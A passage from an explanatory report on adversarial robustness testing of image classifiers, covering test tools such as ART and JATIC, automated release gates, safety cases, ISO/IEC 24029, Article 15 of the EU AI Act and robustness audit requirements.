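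The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a CDAO programme that produces a family of tools. *CDAO JATIC*, by the software company Kitware, says that defence programmes used to build their own test tools, which often didn't work together. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists the main JATIC tools, including ART and Armory. Others analyse datasets, show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, or simulate realistic changes in the sensor and the scene. Kitware develops the last two kinds.

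IBM also made HEART, a version of ART for JATIC that follows the programme's common interface. HEART contains a selected part of the ART library, so a result from HEART does not independently confirm one from ART.

For the bracket test, ART could supply the attacks, Kitware's simulator could imitate dirty lenses and ageing lamps, and Dioptra or Armory could organise repeated runs. The team would still have to choose the threat model, the budget and the adaptive attack.

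Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a flaw in the ART component that loads models from storage, in versions up to 1.20.1. An attacker can use this flaw to run code on the test machine through a doctored model file, so a team should test models from outside sources on an isolated computer.

### Automated release gates

A release gate is a program that blocks a new version of a model unless its test results meet set thresholds. Software teams already run gates of this kind whenever someone changes the code. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes an open-source example for machine learning, which works in six phases:

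1. Screen the model for gradient masking and make a quick estimate of its robustness from its internal features.
2. Attack it under several norms and with other kinds of change, such as rotations.
3. Evaluate the defences.
4. Match the results to the requirements of laws and standards.
5. Write reports, including one in SARIF, a file format that software development tools can read.
6. Compare the results with the thresholds and pass or fail the model.

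Screening first makes sense because it takes a few seconds and can show that a longer attack needs a different design. For the largest network in Talluri's timing table, the whole process took 863 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack.

The gate's main masking check averages the size of the input gradient over many images and raises an alarm if the result is above 0.1, so a network whose gradients have vanished would score close to zero and pass. Two other checks test for a gap between white-box and black-box attacks and for gradients that change a lot under noise. The gate reports masking only when at least two of the three checks raise an alarm, so it could miss vanishing gradients even when the attack comparison detects them.

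Auto-ART also computes an overall security score:

0.4 × clean accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified robustness.

In this sum, a gain of 10 points in clean accuracy offsets a rise of 10 points in the attack success rate. A gate that used only the overall score could therefore pass a new version that is more accurate but easier to attack. The bracket team's separate limits prevent this.

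Talluri's single-author preprint is a useful example of how to arrange a gate, but it is weak evidence about robustness. Its experiments use ten CIFAR-10 networks, and Talluri tuned the quick estimate's thresholds on the same ten. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness across norms as 23.5 points, but the body gives that gap as 11.2 points and uses 23.5 for the drop from single-norm robustness to the worst case. In one illustration, a network passes a 40% threshold in a single norm and then loses 23.5 points in the worst case, but it started at 70.69%, so it would still have passed.

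A team that runs a gate many times also needs to guard against versions that pass by luck. Under the bracket team's rule, a version whose true robust accuracy is exactly 70% has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing. If the developers submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh brackets, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same brackets doesn't solve the problem, because the developers will gradually adjust the model to them. It seems best to use the automatic gate to reject bad versions early, and to reserve a separate set of brackets and an adaptive attack for the few versions that might be released.

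### How the result enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The bracket test supplies evidence, but the safety case must still include an argument for what follows from it.

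AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system, the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. A stress test belongs mainly in the verification stage, where developers use tests, formal proofs or both to argue that the model meets each requirement. An argument from tests depends on several claims: the model passed, the test data suit the requirement, the test platform resembles the real one, and the testers worked independently of the developers.

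For an adversarial test, the case also needs a claim that the attack was strong enough, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. The list doesn't include one, but the 2021 guidance allows developers to add other lines of argument, so the bracket team could claim that its attacks found nearly all the harmful changes within the budget. The masking checks and the adaptive attack would be the evidence. The inference from that evidence to the claim is probably the weakest in the case, because no number of failed attacks can prove the claim. If the team had relied on the standard suite, its estimate of robust accuracy would have been at least 5.7 points too high on those 1,000 brackets.

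The step from a real requirement to a performance threshold is also weak. In their road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. They turn this and two other requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a measure that combines how many signs the detector finds with how often it raises a false alarm. A detector that finds the sign in only 90% of frames, with no false alarms, can score 0.90 and so meet the new requirement while failing the original one. Paterson and colleagues do say that developers must show that the threshold is sufficient.

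Pixel budgets raise the same difficulty. Paterson and colleagues note that robustness to small changes around an image "can lose semantic meaning, which is crucial for safety". They suggest measuring some changes in more familiar terms. For fog, developers would simulate increasing amounts and find the level at which the detector no longer meets its requirement. An engineer can interpret that level more easily than a pixel budget, but someone still has to show that the simulated fog resembles real fog. The bracket team's 50 lacquered parts provide this kind of check, and its claim about suppliers is only as reliable as that small experiment.

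A safety case can also overlook a kind of failure entirely. Paterson and colleagues report an example from applying AMLAS to a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once the tool was in use, hazards emerged that the developers had not identified at the design stage. In one, the tool correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. This error would have passed a test that compared only the labels. Because of this finding, the developers reconsidered their original hazard analysis.

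That failure did not involve an attacker, but a stress test has the same limitation because it searches only for errors its designers defined. Public results from adversarial tests of working systems are harder to find than tools for running such tests. For example, the US Department of Energy describes a testbed called Mjölnir, where energy companies can upload their models and test them against attacks, but the description doesn't include results for any particular model.

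Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the choice of data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence still holds during use. They are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies. The published examples show that developers can build a safety case with it, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents or resist attackers better.

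## What do standards, laws and auditors ask for?

Standards and laws on robustness mostly regulate the testing process. Developers have to decide what to test, justify their choices, keep records and test again when something changes. The bracket team would probably have found no official threat model, budget or pass mark if it had looked for one. Developers set the numbers themselves, which is sensible because a budget that suits lacquered brackets may make no sense for X-rays. But it also means that a weak test can meet some of the requirements.

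### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a series called *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1, from March 2021, is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements. It surveys statistical methods, formal methods (mathematical proofs) and empirical methods such as field trials and benchmarks. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European edition of the same text.

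Part 1 also sets out a workflow. According to Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 24029*, a team first sets robustness goals that reflect what stakeholders and regulators need, then plans its tests, including the data and the criteria for interpreting the results, and finally runs the tests. The bracket team worked in much the same order.

ISO/IEC's part 2 (2023) is a full international standard and covers formal methods. The developer describes the network in a precise mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. These are the same three outcomes that verifiers produce in the yearly competition. The requirement can concern any of four properties:

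- stability: the output stays the same under every permitted change;
- sensitivity: the output varies only within a set limit;
- relevance: the inputs that influence the output are acceptable ones;
- reachability: an agent that the network controls can, or can't, get into a given set of states.

Certified robustness is a proof of stability. ISO/IEC concede that formal methods can have trouble with large networks.

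Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the most relevant part for a stress test because it has clauses on attacks. ISO/IEC's draft is dated 8 December 2025, and SFS, the Finnish standards body, took comments on it until 6 April 2026. The final text may differ.

Under the draft, a developer has to specify and justify the changes the system should withstand, and set a threshold before the assessment. The system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than that threshold. ISO/IEC give no figure, so the developer chooses one based on the task, the setting, existing knowledge and good practice.

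Some requirements go beyond what most research papers do. Developers must test changes both separately and in meaningful combinations. The combinations matter because Tramèr and Boneh found that combined attacks can beat networks trained to resist each one. After release, developers must regularly collect new data from use and check the system against the original thresholds. They should also check whether moving to hardware with less precise arithmetic has made the network less robust.

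The draft covers attacks in much less detail. One short clause explains how to measure adversarial robustness: fix a maximum perturbation, alter the inputs, and compute the share that the network misclassifies. It suggests FGSM, PGD and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques", an odd choice because people normally use the last of these to explain a network, not to attack it. The clause doesn't specify a norm, a number of steps or a check for gradient masking.

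This leaves room for a very misleading pass. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples was right on 90.3% of unmodified images and 95.1% of images altered by FGSM. Its drop in performance is therefore

90.3 − 95.1 = −4.8 points,

which is below any threshold a developer might set, including zero. Under PGD, the same network failed on every image. The draft does require developers to justify how they produced the altered test data, so a competent reviewer could reject a test that used only FGSM. But the reviewer would have to know why from somewhere else.

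Judging a network by its drop in performance also favours inaccurate networks. The certified CNN-7 network falls from 57.19% to no lower than 35.49% at 8/255, a drop of at most 21.7 points. Mądry and colleagues' network falls from 87.14% to 44.04% under AutoAttack, or 43.1 points. If the largest allowed drop were 30 points, CNN-7 would pass and Mądry and colleagues' network would fail, even though the latter scores higher both with and without an attack. A separate minimum for robust accuracy, like the one the bracket team used, avoids this problem.

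### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and those built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

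The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests remedies such as backup systems. The next paragraph requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists attacks that developers may have to address, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

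Machine-learning researchers would call resistance to both fog and PGD "robustness", but the Act treats fog as a matter of robustness and PGD as a matter of cybersecurity. A developer who has tested only for fog and blur can't use the results to show that a classifier resists attackers. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the two vocabularies and find several shortcomings in the provisions.

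It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. Someone who breaks into a network clearly does, but a job applicant who hides keywords in a CV might not, because applicants are allowed to submit CVs.

The word "appropriate" leaves the most room for interpretation. The article requires both appropriate accuracy and appropriate cybersecurity, but robust classifiers usually make more errors on unmodified inputs than ordinary classifiers do, and the article gives no rule for balancing the two. It also doesn't specify a perturbation norm, a perturbation budget or how much the attacker knows. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) has to justify its choices based on the system's risks and circumstances.

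Article 15 calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, but it doesn't require the classifier itself to withstand them. A provider might limit access, flag suspicious inputs and send doubtful cases to a person. An AutoAttack score alone therefore doesn't prove either compliance or a breach.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that providers can be fined for breaches up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

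### Deadlines and missing standards

Providers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The National Law Review reports that the first major amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into products under the EU's harmonised safety laws.

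The duties were delayed partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes a wish to give companies the standards before the duties begin. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the standards, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers replaced this link with fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply even if the standards are late.

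Harmonised standards, which the EU has requested and formally recognised, matter because authorities presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements it covers. This rule is called presumption of conformity. European bodies have adopted part of ISO/IEC 24029, but that alone doesn't give it this presumption. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the Commission's request for standards.

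Work on the cybersecurity half of Article 15 is well advanced. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282, is meant to support the paragraph on attacks. Its clauses cover choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria. It groups countermeasures under the Act's headings, from "prevent" to "control".

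According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the standard will give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. That would fill the largest gap in Article 15. However, the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it probably describes how developers can set a criterion rather than giving figures for particular uses. DIN lists 15 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the draft.

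Standards for robustness are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows an earlier plan for part 2 of the standard prEN 18229 to cover accuracy and robustness together. By July 2026, part 2 covered transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg. According to the same summary, the European AI committee has published 18 standards and reports and has 35 under development. The published ones include the quality-management standard for the Act, but no standard on the summary's main list has robustness in its title.

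Accuracy now has its own part, part 4, and DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on it. The cybersecurity draft took about 18 months from project start to public comment. At that pace, part 4 would reach public comment in February 2028, two months after the first deadline, though it may go faster if the committee can reuse text from the earlier plan. It is less clear where robustness will be covered, and companies with stand-alone systems should be prepared to justify their own tests.

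### Guidance from NIST, ETSI and the FDA

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), is a reference work that sets no requirements, and NIST's broader framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. The taxonomy identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the kinds of defence that have held up against evasion attacks, but notes that they reduce accuracy and require more computation. A company can't solve the problem just by installing a known defence.

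*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, covers AI security more generally. ETSI developed it from a UK government code of practice. Under that code, developers must test a model as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and the organisations that operate the system must test before deployment. The code recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The ETSI standard isn't meant for academics who build systems only for research, as most of the people whose networks appear on RobustBench do.

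Among sector regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration lists model evasion through adversarial inputs as a threat in its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI, alongside data poisoning and model theft. It recommends that manufacturers explain how they deal with such risks but, like the others, sets no perturbation budget. The manufacturer of a classifier that reads scans would have to work out who could alter an image between the scanner and the doctor, and by how much.

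### What an auditor needs

An auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim, which is a broader task than the tester's job of reporting what happened under certain conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to list everything that a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement, and added a 44th after two of them pointed out that systems often depend on outside suppliers.

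Several of them bear on adversarial testing:

- **Scope.** The audit should define the claim, the boundary of the system, the kinds of disturbance, the assumptions and any exclusions, with reasons. There is no separate requirement for a threat model, so the assumptions about the attacker have to go here.
- **Attacks.** Auditors should probe the model with defined changes, including adversarial examples, and add other methods where one isn't enough.
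- **Access.** A policy should specify which data, code, logs and model details the auditor can see. An independent auditor needs enough access to support the claim.
- **Evidence.** The report should describe the system, the data, the findings, the limitations and the remaining risks, and how others can reproduce the result.
- **Outside components.** The audit should identify models, data and services that other organisations control, and explain how limited access to them weakens the conclusion.
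- **Reassessment.** The audit should be repeated at intervals, or when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change.

An audit's result may depend on how much access the auditor has. Besides black-box and white-box access, Owotogbe and colleagues describe outside-the-box access, where the auditor may also see code, documents and internal test results. In the bracket case, a black-box auditor could have run Square Attack, but not the team's adaptive attack, which needed gradients and knowledge of the median filter. An auditor who didn't know about the filter would probably have reported a robust accuracy that was too high.

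The requirement to reassess after new attacks is demanding because researchers publish them all the time. Most of these attacks barely lower the scores of well-tested networks, so an auditor would need a rule for when to rerun the test, such as when a new attack beats the old ones on a similar model.

Practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings, and 41 of the 43 original requirements met the researchers' standard for strong support. These results may overstate how much weight the list should carry, because it is hard to disagree with a statement such as "data should be checked for errors". The researchers also invited 1,720 people and got 143 responses, so those who already cared about robustness audits may well be overrepresented.

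The search for papers was also slanted towards studies of practitioners, because it required words such as "practitioner" or "developer", along with "interview" or "survey". Owotogbe and colleagues added these terms to reduce irrelevant results and acknowledge that they could have missed useful studies. A technical paper on breaking defences would seldom contain these terms, which may be why the list is detailed on governance and documentation but has no requirement for adaptive attacks or checks for gradient masking.

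Owotogbe and colleagues note that nobody has yet tried the full list of requirements in a real audit. The survey shows that practitioners find the requirements relevant, but it is unknown whether an auditor who follows them would catch a bad robustness claim.

### Requirements and benchmark scores

A company that gives an auditor only a RobustBench score supplies some of what the standards, the Act and the auditing study call for, but leaves out a lot.

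| Matter | What they call for | What a RobustBench score supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Assumptions that fit the system's use | Full access to the weights, small pixel changes only |
| Budget | A justified choice | The same fixed budget for every network in a category |
| Pass mark | A threshold set before the test | None |
| Test data | Data that represent actual use | Public research images |
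| Object of the test | The system, or whichever part the claim covers | The classifier alone |
| Strength of the attack | Very little detail | AutoAttack, plus any stronger results from outsiders |
| Later changes | A new assessment | One result for one set of weights |

RobustBench requires a stronger attack than ISO/IEC's draft does. A developer could follow the draft's procedure with a single FGSM step, which would not be enough for a place on RobustBench. The standards so far reflect little of what researchers learned from defences that passed weak tests.

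Benchmarks also make results easier to compare. Owotogbe and colleagues want standardised metrics for this reason, but they also want perturbations and thresholds that fit each application. A single test can't fully do both. A maker of medical scanners could use RobustBench to choose a training method, then test its own classifier on its own scans, with a perturbation budget based on what an attacker could change. The maker would do well to include the benchmark's attacks and an adaptive one in the second test, even where no standard requires it.
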